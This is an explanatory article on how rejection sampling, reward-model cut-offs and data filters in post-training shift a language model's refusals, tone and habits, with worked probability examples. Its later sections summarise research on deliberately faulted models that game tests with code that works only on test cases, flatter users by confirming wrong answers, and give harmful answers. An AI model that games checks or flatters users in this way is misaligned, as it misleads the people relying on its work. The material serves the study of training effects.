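# How rejection sampling and data filtering shape a language model's values

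## How fine-tuning data is sampled, scored and discarded

A large language model is a program that continues text, and developers turn it into an assistant in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous collection of web pages, books and code. It can then continue almost any document, but when given a question, it may answer or just as easily write more questions, as an exam paper would.

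Post-training is all the training after pretraining that turns the text predictor into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to make those answers more probable. The training calculation normally covers only the words of the answer. Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on post-training that the model therefore learns how to respond and not how to ask.

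Preference training uses comparisons between answers. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), a widely used form, each example is a pair of answers to the same prompt, and training makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes answers during training, a scoring rule rates them, and each update makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that scored well.

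Developers combine these stages in different ways. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Japanese open model trained with SFT followed by DPO, without RL. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes specialist models trained with fine-tuning and then RL. The developers then replaced their usual mixed RL stage with on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match its teachers on text the student has written.

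Each of these stages needs examples, and models now write most of the answers used in SFT. A model can write far more answers than developers need, and many will be bad, so developers filter them. A filter is any rule that decides which candidate examples enter the training set. Developers usually filter to improve quality. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) fine-tuned the model GLM-4.6 twice on 1,181 records of an agent at work, once with a filter and once without. The model's average test score was 0.405 before fine-tuning. It fell to 0.205 on the unfiltered records and rose to 0.421 on the filtered ones, so the filter mainly prevented damage. Some developers don't filter for correctness. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used all of its generated records in one phase of SFT without checking whether they were correct.

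Filters written to remove wrong answers and broken text can also change what the finished model refuses, how it sounds and how honest it is.

### One prompt's path

Suppose the prompt is "Which cleaning products are dangerous to mix?" The question is harmless, though it looks a little like a request for a poison gas recipe.

A model first writes several answers to each prompt, called rollouts, which can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. This may be the model in training or a different, usually stronger one, called the teacher model. Lambert recommends 10 to 30 answers per prompt or more, because having fewer makes the choice among them noisy, though several recipes from 2026 use four or eight. Suppose the model writes four in this example. The first declines to help. The second names the dangerous pairs in two sentences. The third gives the same information over a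 page, with headings and repeated advice to consult a professional. The fourth praises the question warmly and then gets a pair wrong.

Developers then score the answers. A reward model does this by giving each answer a number. To build one, people (or another AI) compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to give the preferred answer the higher score. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, only the difference between two scores is meaningful, and it determines the probability that a rater would prefer one answer to the other. A judge is a language model that is prompted, rather than specially trained, to grade answers, often against a rubric, a written set of criteria. In *RubricHub* (2026), each criterion has a weight, and an answer's score is the sum of the weights of the criteria it meets. Answers below a threshold are discarded, and the highest-scoring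 answer that remains becomes the training example. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the result directly.

Heuristic filters then delete some of the remaining data using fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden phrases, a length limit, or a check that the answer has the right format. These filters don't need a learned score.

Developers also remove duplicate prompts. Exact copies are easy to find, but two prompts can have the same meaning in different words. Semantic deduplication finds these with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. The recipe in *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) computes an embedding for every prompt, sorts the prompts into 100 clusters, looks within each cluster for pairs closer than a set distance, and keeps the prompt in each pair that is nearer the cluster's centre. Developers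 also remove prompts that overlap with the public tests they will later use to measure the model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a check for this overlap that combines shared word sequences, embeddings and a judge.

Answers that pass these steps become training targets. The order of the steps varies, and pipelines often remove duplicate prompts before generating any answers. They also don't always discard an answer that fails. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing fine-tuning data, can send a failed answer back to the model that wrote it, along with the judge's feedback, for one rewrite and a second grading.

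*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* describes how its developers used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to write reasoning and answers for prompts from about twenty sources. They removed anything in the wrong format, and then every question about the model itself. gpt-oss-120b then graded each remaining answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, fluency, detail, relevance and overall quality, and the developers kept only answers that scored 5 on all five. Of 50,000 mathematics prompts in one source, between 27,040 and 35,774 remained, depending on how much reasoning the developers had asked for.

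### Three decisions under one name

People say "filtering" for at least three different choices, and a pipeline can be careful about one and careless about another.

The simplest way to choose which answer to keep for a prompt is best-of-k, which means sampling k answers and keeping the one with the highest score. The LLM-jp-4 team needed pairs for DPO, so they sampled four answers per prompt and kept the best and the worst. They used a pair from the general data only if the best answer scored above 6 out of 10 and at least 2 points higher than the worst, and neither answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

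Developers also have to choose which prompts to keep, and a rule for selecting answers can remove prompts without developers noticing. In the textbook chapter *Rejection Sampling*, Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four scored answers to each. One policy keeps the best answer to every prompt. The other pools all twenty answers and keeps the five with the highest scores, which can leave some prompts with no answers in the training data.

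| Prompt | Scores of its four answers | Best per prompt | Top five overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6 | 0.6 | none |

Under the pooled policy, prompt 5 contributes no answers to the fine-tuning data and prompt 3 contributes two. The policy tends to select answers to easy prompts. If prompt 5 were delicate and all its candidate answers were mediocre, the model would get no example of how to handle it.

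Developers often choose prompts deliberately. *EmbodiedMind* (2026) sorts prompts by how the model's own attempts turn out: it drops those on which every attempt fails, limits those on which every attempt succeeds, and keeps the rest. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) shows why easy prompts are limited. The larger of its two models was already right in 85.8% of its samples, so keeping all the correct ones would mostly have retrained it on reactions it had already solved. LLM-jp-4's developers made a choice of prompts that has some bearing on the model's character when they removed questions about the model itself. They replaced these with 249 question-and-answer pairs about the organisation, how the model was made, and safety, drawn from annotators' questions and volunteers' answers, and added a small set on reading its identity from its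 instructions.

After filtering, developers still have to choose how much weight each category gets. In LLM-jp-4, this choice mattered as much as any quality rule. The filtered data filled 162,545 blocks of 64,000 tokens, but the mixture held 82,615 after the developers capped the large sources and repeated the small ones. A Japanese safety dataset called AnswerCarefully filled 10 blocks, and even after the developers repeated it 16 times, it made up only about 0.2% of the mixture. The length of examples can also shift the weights unintentionally. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that can answer with or without written reasoning, reports that examples with reasoning are longer and can dominate training, until the model reasons at length even when the user has switched reasoning off.

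### Where the term comes from

The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it has a different meaning. Statisticians use it to sample from a distribution that is hard to sample directly. They draw from an easier distribution and accept each draw with a probability that depends on how much more common it should be in the target. If the ratio of A's to B's is twice as high in the target as in the easier distribution, they accept every A and half of the B's. The accepted draws then follow the target distribution exactly and still include many B's.

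In machine learning the term usually means a cruder procedure, in which developers sample several answers, keep those that score well and fine-tune on them. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) showed how the two are related in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*. They applied the statistical procedure to language models, with a target that balances a high reward against staying close to the original model. One parameter sets this balance, and its settings range from accepting every answer to accepting only the highest-scoring one, which is the machine-learning usage. They object that accepting only the top answer relies too heavily on the reward model, because any error in the scores passes straight into the data and nothing holds the model near where it started.

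The looser usage took hold between 2021 and 2023. The early users Lambert lists include OpenAI's WebGPT (2021), which answered questions using a web browser, Anthropic's helpful and harmless assistant (2022), and Meta's Llama 2 chat models (2023). A method called RAFT formalised the procedure in 2023. A closely related method chooses the best of several answers when the model is used, but leaves the model itself unchanged. Work on mathematical reasoning adopted a similar procedure, with correctness in place of a preference score. According to *Is it RL or Data?* (2026), a 2023 method known as RFT collected a model's correct solutions and added them to its fine-tuning data, and the ReST methods that followed repeated the cycle of sampling and training.

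The forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, was trained by RL alone and reasoned well, but its text was hard to read and mixed languages. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports that the developers fixed these problems in DeepSeek-R1 by adding SFT and rejection sampling to the RL.

*Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi et al., 2026) calls the method standard for training agents. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for robots that takes in images and text, is a recent example. The developers first trained a model by SFT and RL until it reasoned well, then had it attempt each question four times. They kept an attempt if its final answer passed the check already used in RL and a language model judged the reasoning coherent, free of repetition and grounded in the image. They also favoured questions on which the surviving attempts agreed.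 About a million examples remained. The developers fine-tuned the pretrained model afresh on these because the RL model's own habits had become narrow. The new model could therefore learn from the first round of RL only through text that had passed the filters.

RL may be closer to data filtering than its mathematics suggests. *Is it RL or Data?* cites a 2025 argument that GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, amounts to repeated, filtered SFT under common assumptions.

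### How a quality rule becomes a value

Here, a model's "values" are the normative priorities its answers express, which filtering could affect. They are measured by behaviour, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), a study of Anthropic's Claude, similarly defines a value as any normative consideration that appears to influence a response to a subjective question, and identifies values from observable answers. By this definition, whether a model declines the cleaning question and how many warnings it attaches are evidence of its values.

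In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how models' stances change during post-training. They put 550 questions on 11 contested topics to models at many points in the process, sampled five answers to each, and had GPT-4o classify every answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. They then fine-tuned the same base models on two popular datasets. On immigration, training a small Llama 3 model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised its share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of everyday tasks, raised the share of neutral answers by 1 point and the share of supporting answers by 15. The likely cause is that the answers in WildChat came from GPT-3.5, which tended to be noncommittal. People who choose WildChat for its real conversations can therefore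 make their models more neutral without intending to.

That experiment compared whole datasets, but filters can also change a model's behavior in unintended ways. SFT raises the probability of the entire answer, including its tone, its caveats and its willingness to help. A filter also keeps or discards the entire answer, usually based on a single score. Of the four answers about cleaning products, a filter that requires full marks for detail will probably discard the refusal and the two-sentence reply and keep the long one with all its warnings. Applying that rule to a hundred thousand prompts may make the model more willing to answer, wordier and more likely to add warnings, although whoever wrote "detail" into the rubric had no opinion about refusals. A rule that deletes any text about toxic gas would do the reverse and leave only the refusal.

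Sometimes a single filter applies both technical and moral rules. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a rule-based filter for "low-quality data", such as endless repetition, personal information and harmful content. Deciding what counts as harmful is a moral judgement, but here it is part of the same clean-up step as removing repetition, which is a technical fault.

The clearest measured case of such a side effect involves a working habit, how often an agent calls tools. In *CacheRL* (2026), researchers training an agent to use software tools kept only examples whose answers GPT-5 had rated at least 3 out of 5. The 673 remaining examples came from a pool already limited to short runs and averaged 1.5 tool calls each, compared with 8.1 in the original data. Training on them alone cut the model's tool-calling rate from 83% to 52%. Mixing the original data back in restored the habit and preserved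 the improvement in answers.

A filter can only shift a trait on which the candidates differ. If all four answers to the cleaning question had been refusals, no threshold could have selected a helpful one. Bhatia and colleagues found the same limit in preference training. The chosen and rejected answers in standard preference datasets took nearly the same stances, and training on them did little to change the values that SFT had set. The values did change when the researchers trained on pairs they had built to disagree clearly.

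## How choosing among answers changes a model's behaviour

When the candidate answers to a prompt differ in some trait, such as whether they are refusals, the rule for choosing among them determines how common that trait becomes in the training data. For the usual rules, the size of the change depends on how common the trait was among the candidates and how it relates to the score.

### Thresholds

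In terms of probability, applying a threshold t is conditioning: the surviving answers follow the model's own distribution, restricted to those that score t or more. If the model writes answer y with probability p(y), and y passes, its probability among the survivors is

p(y | score ≥ t) = p(y) ÷ P(score ≥ t)

Answers that score below the threshold t have probability zero after selection. Answers that pass keep their relative probabilities, so one that was twice as likely as another still is.

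The effect on a trait is easiest to follow in odds, meaning the share of answers with the trait divided by the share without it:

new odds = old odds × (pass rate with the trait ÷ pass rate without it)

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident and half are hedged, and a quality filter passes 60% of the confident ones and 40% of the hedged ones. Out of 100 answers, 30 confident and 20 hedged ones survive, so the training set is 60% confident. If the developers fine-tune the model on this set, sample new answers and apply the same filter, the confident share rises to 69%, and a third round raises it to 77%. Each round multiplies the ratio of confident to hedged answers by 1.5, even though the filter still passes many hedged answers.

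This calculation assumes that the retrained model copies the proportions in its data exactly, that the developers add no other data, and that the pass rates stay the same. The last assumption is probably the weakest. The hedged answers that pass the first round may be the better ones, in which case the gap in pass rates would narrow. If the developers raise the threshold as the model improves, the gap could widen instead.

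Sampling more answers per prompt doesn't change the shares in this example. It only gives the developers more data with the same mix.

### Exact rejection sampling

A threshold treats all passing answers alike. The statistical procedure that gave rejection sampling its name accepts each answer with a probability that rises smoothly with its score. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, state the rule for a reward r that never exceeds some maximum r_max. The probability of accepting an answer is

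exp((r − r_max) / α)

An answer with the maximum reward always passes. Lowering the parameter α makes the rule stricter. An answer one point below the maximum passes 37% of the time when α = 1 and 0.7% of the time when α = 0.2.

The accepted answers follow a distribution proportional to p(y) × exp(r/α). This distribution maximises the average reward minus α times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the distribution has moved from the original model's. Liu and colleagues aimed for this balance between reward and closeness to the original model. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model supplies the reward, usually aims for the same balance. In principle, developers can therefore reach the target of RLHF just by discarding answers.

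The exact rule is wasteful because α is often small in practice, and the rule then rejects nearly every answer. Developers therefore prefer rules that always keep a fixed fraction of the answers. Anil and colleagues prove that these rules solve the same kind of problem with a different reward. For any rule that is more likely to accept higher-scoring answers, an answer's effective reward is α times the logarithm of its probability of being accepted.

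This result can be used to work out what a filter encourages. If answers with headings are twice as likely to pass as otherwise similar answers without them, the filter acts like a reward that adds α × log 2 for headings, whatever its rubric was meant to measure. The result also applies to duplicate removal. When a rule keeps one answer from each group of near-copies, each copy's chance of acceptance shrinks as the group grows, so the rule effectively rewards rarity. The paper's experiments concern generators of images, layouts and molecules, but the proof doesn't depend on the kind of model.

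### Best-of-k

Best-of-k depends only on the order of the scores, so the size of the winner's lead doesn't matter. Let F(y) be the share of the model's answers that score no higher than y. The best of k independent samples scores no higher than y only if all k of them do, which has probability F(y)^k. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses this to derive the exact probability of selecting y, which is F(y)^k minus the k-th power of the share of answers that score strictly lower than y.

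Researchers had long used a simple formula for the KL divergence between best-of-k answers and the model's ordinary ones:

log k − (k − 1)/k

Beirami and colleagues proved that this formula is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much smaller. The bound grows slowly, from 0.64 at k = 4 to 1.84 at k = 16 and 3.17 at k = 64. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. Its divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as k increases. The formula is accurate when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice among the k samples, as with long pieces of text. They also showed that a best-of-k answer beats a single fresh answer at most k/(k + 1) of the time, which is 80% for k = 4.

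Selection can change a trait a lot even when the divergence is low. Suppose 20% of a model's answers to a certain kind of prompt are refusals, and any answer that complies outscores any refusal. Best-of-4 then keeps a refusal only when all four samples are refusals, so refusals make up 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, of the resulting training set. If refusals always outscore compliant answers instead, best-of-4 keeps a refusal unless all four samples comply, and the share of refusals becomes 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. The divergence bound is 0.64 in both cases.

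These two cases are the extremes. If a trait appears in a share p of the model's answers, choosing one of k answers can't make that share lower than p^k or higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k, whatever the scoring rule.

| Share before selection | Possible range after best-of-4 | Possible range after best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% to 3.9% | 0% to 15% |
| 20% | 0.16% to 59% | 0% to 97% |
| 50% | 6% to 94% | 0% to 100% |
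| 99% | 96% to 100% | 85% to 100% |

One round of best-of-4 can nearly eliminate a habit that appears in about a fifth of answers, but it can't make a rare habit common.

The example assumes that the samples are independent, that the fine-tuned model copies its data, and that every prompt has the same 20% refusal rate. Real refusals are likely to cluster on certain prompts. If the model always refuses a fifth of the prompts and never refuses the rest, the four candidates for each prompt are either all refusals or all answers, and best-of-4 leaves refusals at exactly 20%. The effect of selection therefore depends on how much answers to the same prompt vary, which can't be worked out from the overall refusal rate.

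### When a trait rises or falls

In practice, the scores of answers with and without a trait usually overlap. Africa and Mani (2026) prove a result for this case in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. If, for a given prompt, the probability that an answer has the trait never falls as its score rises, best-of-k leaves the trait at least as common as it was, and a larger k never makes it rarer. If that probability never rises with the score, the reverse holds.

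The highest of k scores tends to be higher than the score of a single random answer, and it tends to rise as k grows. Since the score alone determines which answer wins, the winner has the trait with probability η at that highest score. If η increases with the score, the winner therefore becomes more likely to have the trait as k grows.

The trait need only accompany a high score, not cause it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact size of the change. It equals k times the covariance between the trait and F(y)^(k−1), where F(y) is again the share of answers scoring no higher than y. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this becomes

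change = k × p(1 − p) × D

where D is the average of F^(k−1) among answers with the trait minus its average among the others. In the example where refusals always win, p(1 − p) is 0.16 and D is 0.61, so the change is 4 × 0.16 × 0.61, or 39 percentage points, which takes 20% to 59%. The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the trait divides the answers evenly and shrinks to nothing as p approaches 0 or 1. The formula's direction held in their experiment on sycophancy, where best-of-k made it more common on prompts whose agreeing answers had the higher average reward and less common on the others.

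### Repeated rounds and the loss of variety

Many developers sample, filter and retrain more than once. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a model trains repeatedly on its own selected output. In this setting, a person or a reward model picks one of K candidates with probability proportional to exp(r), where r is the candidate's reward, so better candidates are more likely to be chosen. The next model is then trained on the chosen candidates.

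When K is very large, each round multiplies the probability of every answer by exp(r) and rescales. After t rounds the total factor is exp(t × r), which is what RLHF would produce with α = 1/t. Each additional round therefore has the same effect as lowering α, which lets the model move further from its starting point, even if the developers change no settings. A small K slows this process because no answer can become more than K times as likely in one round.

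Ferbach and colleagues also show that improvement reduces variety. In each round, the average of exp(r) rises by at least an amount proportional to its variance, so the model improves faster when its answers differ more in reward. But it improves by dropping low-reward answers, so these differences eventually disappear. In the limit, the model produces only answers with the highest reward available at the start, and keeps its original variety among them.

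They illustrated this with a small image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes. In each round, the model generated 50,000 images and was retrained on 2,500 selected using a reward. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an aeroplane, the model collapsed to aeroplanes, as expected. In the other experiment, which is closer to an ordinary quality filter, the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image belonged to any class, with none preferred. The class shares still grew more unequal with each round, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others.

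Adding original data limits the drift. When Ferbach and colleagues mixed two parts real images with one part filtered output, the classes stayed roughly even and the average reward still rose. They proved that the drift is limited if filtered output makes up less than 1/K of the training mix (a quarter when K = 4). This condition is sufficient but not necessary, and their experiment, which used a third, suggests that a larger share can work. CacheRL's developers similarly mixed their original data back in to restore tool use.

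People's preferences may also change in response to what a model produces. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by letting users' tastes drift towards the model's current output. If the model trains only on selected output, an option with a large enough early lead takes over completely, and a larger K speeds this up. In the paper's main experiment on CIFAR-10, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, while users who initially preferred cats drove the same model towards cats. When 90% of each training batch came from the original images, both runs stayed close to an even mix.

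Which data developers add back can matter as much as how much they add. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes, out of ten, to keep at least 8% of the output. All four ended below that target, at 5.9% to 7.7%, when half of every batch was original data drawn evenly from the classes. When they cut the original data to a third of the batch but chose it to favour those four classes, all four ended above the target. Real data is also a weaker defence against deliberate manipulation. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of it failed to protect a model when some of the people choosing among outputs were malicious.

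These theories assume a model that can match any distribution exactly, and most of the experiments use small image generators over 10 or 20 rounds. A language model trained for two or three rounds with plenty of other data mixed in should drift much less, so the theories predict the direction of the drift better than its speed.

### An experiment on deliberately misaligned models

Africa and Mani, of the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether consistency training changes undesirable behaviour in language models. Consistency training is a family of methods that train a model to answer consistently across different samples, wordings or formats. It includes forms of rejection sampling that score answers by the model's own confidence.

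They began by fine-tuning seven open models, with between 7 and 70 billion parameters, to have known faults. This gave them 108 faulty models of four kinds:

- Models with reward hacking gamed the test of a task, for instance by writing code that worked only on the test cases.
- Models with emergent misalignment had learned from risky financial advice and gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects too.
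- Models with a spurious correlation judged restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned the ambiance.
- Models with sycophancy confirmed users' wrong answers to problems about greatest common divisors.

Each faulty model then answered new prompts. The researchers used one of the methods to turn these answers into training data, fine-tuned the model on that data, and compared how often the fault appeared before and after.

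Of the seven methods, three select or discard answers. Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model assigns the highest average probability per token. Diverse decoding generates three answers by different procedures and keeps the one that a separate ranking model scores highest. Multi-view consistency drops an answer unless it agrees with the model's answer in at least one other format. Two more methods use answers without choosing among them. In self-refinement, the model rewrites its own draft, and in self-rewarding, it writes one answer and scores it. The last two methods use the training calculation to push a model to respond to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue, by matching either its outputs or its internal activations.

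| Fault | Runs | Runs in which the fault became rarer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | 160 | 115 | 72% |
| Reward hacking | 175 | 111 | 63% |
| Spurious correlation | 173 | 86 | 50% |
| Sycophancy | 174 | 43 | 25% |

Africa and Mani report a total of 602 runs. The rows add up to 682 because they include 160 runs of the two cue-based methods, but the total includes only 80 of those.

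Much of the improvement in reward hacking came from the cue-based methods, with which it became rarer in 39 of 40 runs. Without them, it became rarer in 72 of 135 runs, just over half, and emergent misalignment became rarer in 77 of 120. The cue-based methods may also have damaged the models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing earns 25%, models trained with them averaged 28% and 26%, against about 52% for the other methods. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from models that were no longer capable of the fault. Excluding these methods hardly changes the result for sycophancy, which still became rarer in 25% of runs (34 of 134).

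The average changes were small compared with the starting rates. Across the five methods that produce training answers, reward hacking fell by about 9 percentage points from about 76%, and emergent misalignment fell by about 2 points from 18%. Sycophancy rose by about 4 points from 78%. Results varied widely between runs, so Africa and Mani emphasise the direction of the changes over their size.

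Training also changed behaviour that the researchers had not set out to change. StrongREJECT is a set of forbidden requests, and a higher score on it means more harmful compliance. Scores rose in 489 of 494 runs, from an average of 0.003 to 0.113.

### How much of the change comes from selection

If selection caused the fall in reward hacking, choosing from more candidates should have produced a larger fall. Africa and Mani varied the number of candidates, k, from 1 to 16 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whose reward hacking rate started at 23%. The table gives changes relative to that starting rate, so a 22% fall brings the rate down to about 18%.

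| k | Self-confidence | Diverse decoding | Self-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −17% | −15% | −22% |
| 2 | −12% | +10% | −12% |
| 4 | −20% | +5% | −7% |
| 8 | −17% | −7% | 0% |
| 16 | −10% | −10% | −7% |

Two of the methods showed their largest fall at k = 1, even though that setting leaves only one answer and so nothing to choose from. The third method's fall at k = 1 was close to its largest. Increasing k did not steadily improve the results.

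The researchers also measured η directly, by sorting candidates into ten groups by score and counting how many in each group showed the fault. In most cases, the rate varied by less than 10 points across the groups. In one typical case, reward hacking ranged from 47% to 56%. If that rate changed linearly from group to group, best-of-3 would shift it by only about 2 points, so selection of this kind can't explain the larger falls.

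A control experiment suggests that fine-tuning a model on its own answers to new prompts is enough to weaken reward hacking and emergent misalignment, even without scoring or selection. The researchers had faulty models write one answer per prompt, always taking the most probable next token, and fine-tuned them on those answers. Reward hacking became rarer in 70% of these runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, which matches or beats most of the consistency methods. Replacing half of the training answers with ones from a stronger 70-billion-parameter model shrank the relative fall in reward hacking from 25% to 2%, so the source of the answers also matters.

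Unlike the other faults, sycophancy rose by 4.2 points under both self-confidence and multi-view consistency. In the control, it fell by an average of 0.7 points. Africa and Mani conclude that scoring and selection drive the rise in sycophancy, even though they explain little of the fall in the other faults.

This conclusion is plausible but not secure. Sycophancy fell slightly on average in the control, but it became rarer in only 6 of 20 runs. Most of the other methods also sampled answers with some randomness, which the control did not. In direct comparisons on the same models, only multi-view consistency raised sycophancy significantly more than the control did. Self-refinement and self-rewarding, which don't choose among answers, produced the largest average rises, 7.8 and 6.0 points. Diverse decoding, which does choose among answers, lowered sycophancy by 1.7 points. The score curves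 for sycophancy were also nearly flat, so under the researchers' proposition, selection should have had little effect on it. Something in the way these methods process answers appears to encourage sycophancy, but the experiment doesn't isolate it.

The test closest to ordinary rejection sampling used an external reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. The faulty models wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers fine-tuned the faulty models on the highest-scoring answers. Over 20 runs for each fault, reward hacking became rarer in 13 and emergent misalignment in 15, but sycophancy became rarer in only 2. Sycophancy rose consistently but only slightly, by 1.5 points on average. This suggests that the pattern isn't limited to models scoring themselves, and that reward models' preferences matter.

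Africa and Mani explain the contrast by proposing that some faults are brittle and others are coherent. Reward hacking took many forms in their data, from repeating a question to guessing at test cases, and training on a fresh set of answers may break up such a varied set of behaviours. Sycophantic answers followed one template of validation and praise, which training could easily reinforce. As a rough measure, they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, and found about ten times more divergence for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Which faults are brittle may depend on model size. In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking fell in none of the ten runs and rose by an average of 23 points, perhaps because larger models hack more consistently. This reversal is tentative because the researchers ran these models with only one random seed.

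The rise in sycophancy also depended on the model's earlier training. Consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that had only been pretrained before the researchers added the fault, but the average change in the instruction-tuned version was −0.2 points. Developers may therefore see little effect when they apply these methods to a model that has already been through preference training, and have more reason to check for sycophancy afterwards when they start from a pretrained model. All of these figures come from faults the researchers added deliberately, and the models learned sycophancy from about 20 arithmetic examples, so the results may not apply to the milder flattery of ordinary assistants.

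## Reward-model scores as a cut-off

The effect of selection depends on what the scores measure. In many pipelines they come from a reward model.

### Training on comparisons

Developers usually start from an existing language model and replace the layer that predicts the next token with one that produces a single number, r. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the two scores into a probability:

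P(chosen answer preferred) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected)))

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is minus the logarithm of this probability. When the two scores are equal, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer leads by 2 points, the probability rises to 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by 2 points, the loss is 2.13. Training therefore raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected answer's, most strongly for pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order.

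The loss depends only on differences in score, so adding 5 points to the score of every answer about mixing cleaning products would leave it unchanged. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that comparisons determine the scores for each prompt only up to such a shift. A reward model can therefore rank the answers to each prompt well even if its scores for different prompts aren't comparable.

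### From a score to a cut-off

Keeping the best answer to each prompt avoids this problem, because it compares only answers to the same prompt. But it keeps every prompt, even those with only bad answers. Developers who want to discard those prompts need a cut-off that applies across prompts, either a fixed score threshold or a top fraction of all answers.

A fixed cut-off works best when the score has a defined scale. An example in *CuratorKIT* applies a cut-off of 0.7 to a judge's average mark for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. For preference training, the chosen answer must reach the cut-off and the rejected answer must fall below it. The tool drops any pair in which both answers pass, so the model never trains on a pair of good answers that differ only in tone or opinion. *Unified Text-Image Generation with Weakness-Targeted Post-Training* (2026) reports that a cut-off of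 0.5 for an image generator kept 57.1% of 357,300 samples. The recipe in *RubricHub* discards a prompt if none of its answers passes the cut-off.

A reward model's score has no natural scale, so developers often set the cut-off by rank. For Llama 3, released in 2024, Meta's developers counted an example as high quality if its reward-model score was in the top quarter. They also had a version of Llama 3 grade the examples, and counted those with full marks as high quality. For general English data, the grades covered accuracy, instruction following and tone. The two methods often gave different results. The developers kept examples that passed either one, because this found the most good examples in an internal test. An answer with a poor reward-model score could therefore still be kept if it got full marks from Llama 3.

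### Which prompts a cut-off removes

Ranking solves the problem of scale but still compares scores across prompts. Suppose 10% of prompts are sensitive, and scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for answers to ordinary prompts and −1 for answers to sensitive ones. A threshold of 1 keeps half of the ordinary answers but only 2.3% of the sensitive ones, which reduces sensitive prompts from 10% of the data to 0.5%. Sampling four answers per prompt and keeping the best one if it passes raises their share only to about 1%.

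The answers to sensitive prompts might be worse. But the 2-point gap could also be a shift in scores that the comparisons did not determine, in which case the filter would remove sensitive prompts for reasons unrelated to quality.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing It in Post*, measured how a quality filter changed the mix of prompts in about 100,000 examples from each of two open SFT collections, Tulu and SmolTalk. They kept a single exchange if a language model had rated its prompt excellent and its answer's reward was above the median. Longer conversations needed an excellent prompt and the top rating of 5 for the answers. About 80,000 examples remained. Requests for information fell from 25% of Tulu and 20% of SmolTalk to 12% of the filtered data. The prompt rule contributed to this drop, so the reward cut-off wasn't the only cause. The two rules overlap, though, because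 better-written prompts in single exchanges tended to have higher-scoring answers.

The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on each dataset and on a repaired version, which used looser cut-offs to bring back about 3,000 examples from the depleted categories.

| Training data | Following instructions | School mathematics | Writing code | Average of 14 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu sample | 66.0 | 65.9 | 50.6 | 48.1 |
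| SmolTalk sample | 65.7 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 48.9 |
| Filtered mixture | 64.4 | 66.6 | 48.8 | 48.3 |
| Repaired mixture | 63.9 | 69.5 | 51.2 | 48.6 |

The repair recovered most of the loss in coding but not in instruction following, although it did improve instruction following in a smaller model. These differences are only a few points. When Djuhera and colleagues applied the repaired recipe to the full collections, the 808,000 examples it kept slightly outperformed both originals on average. They didn't measure refusals or tone.

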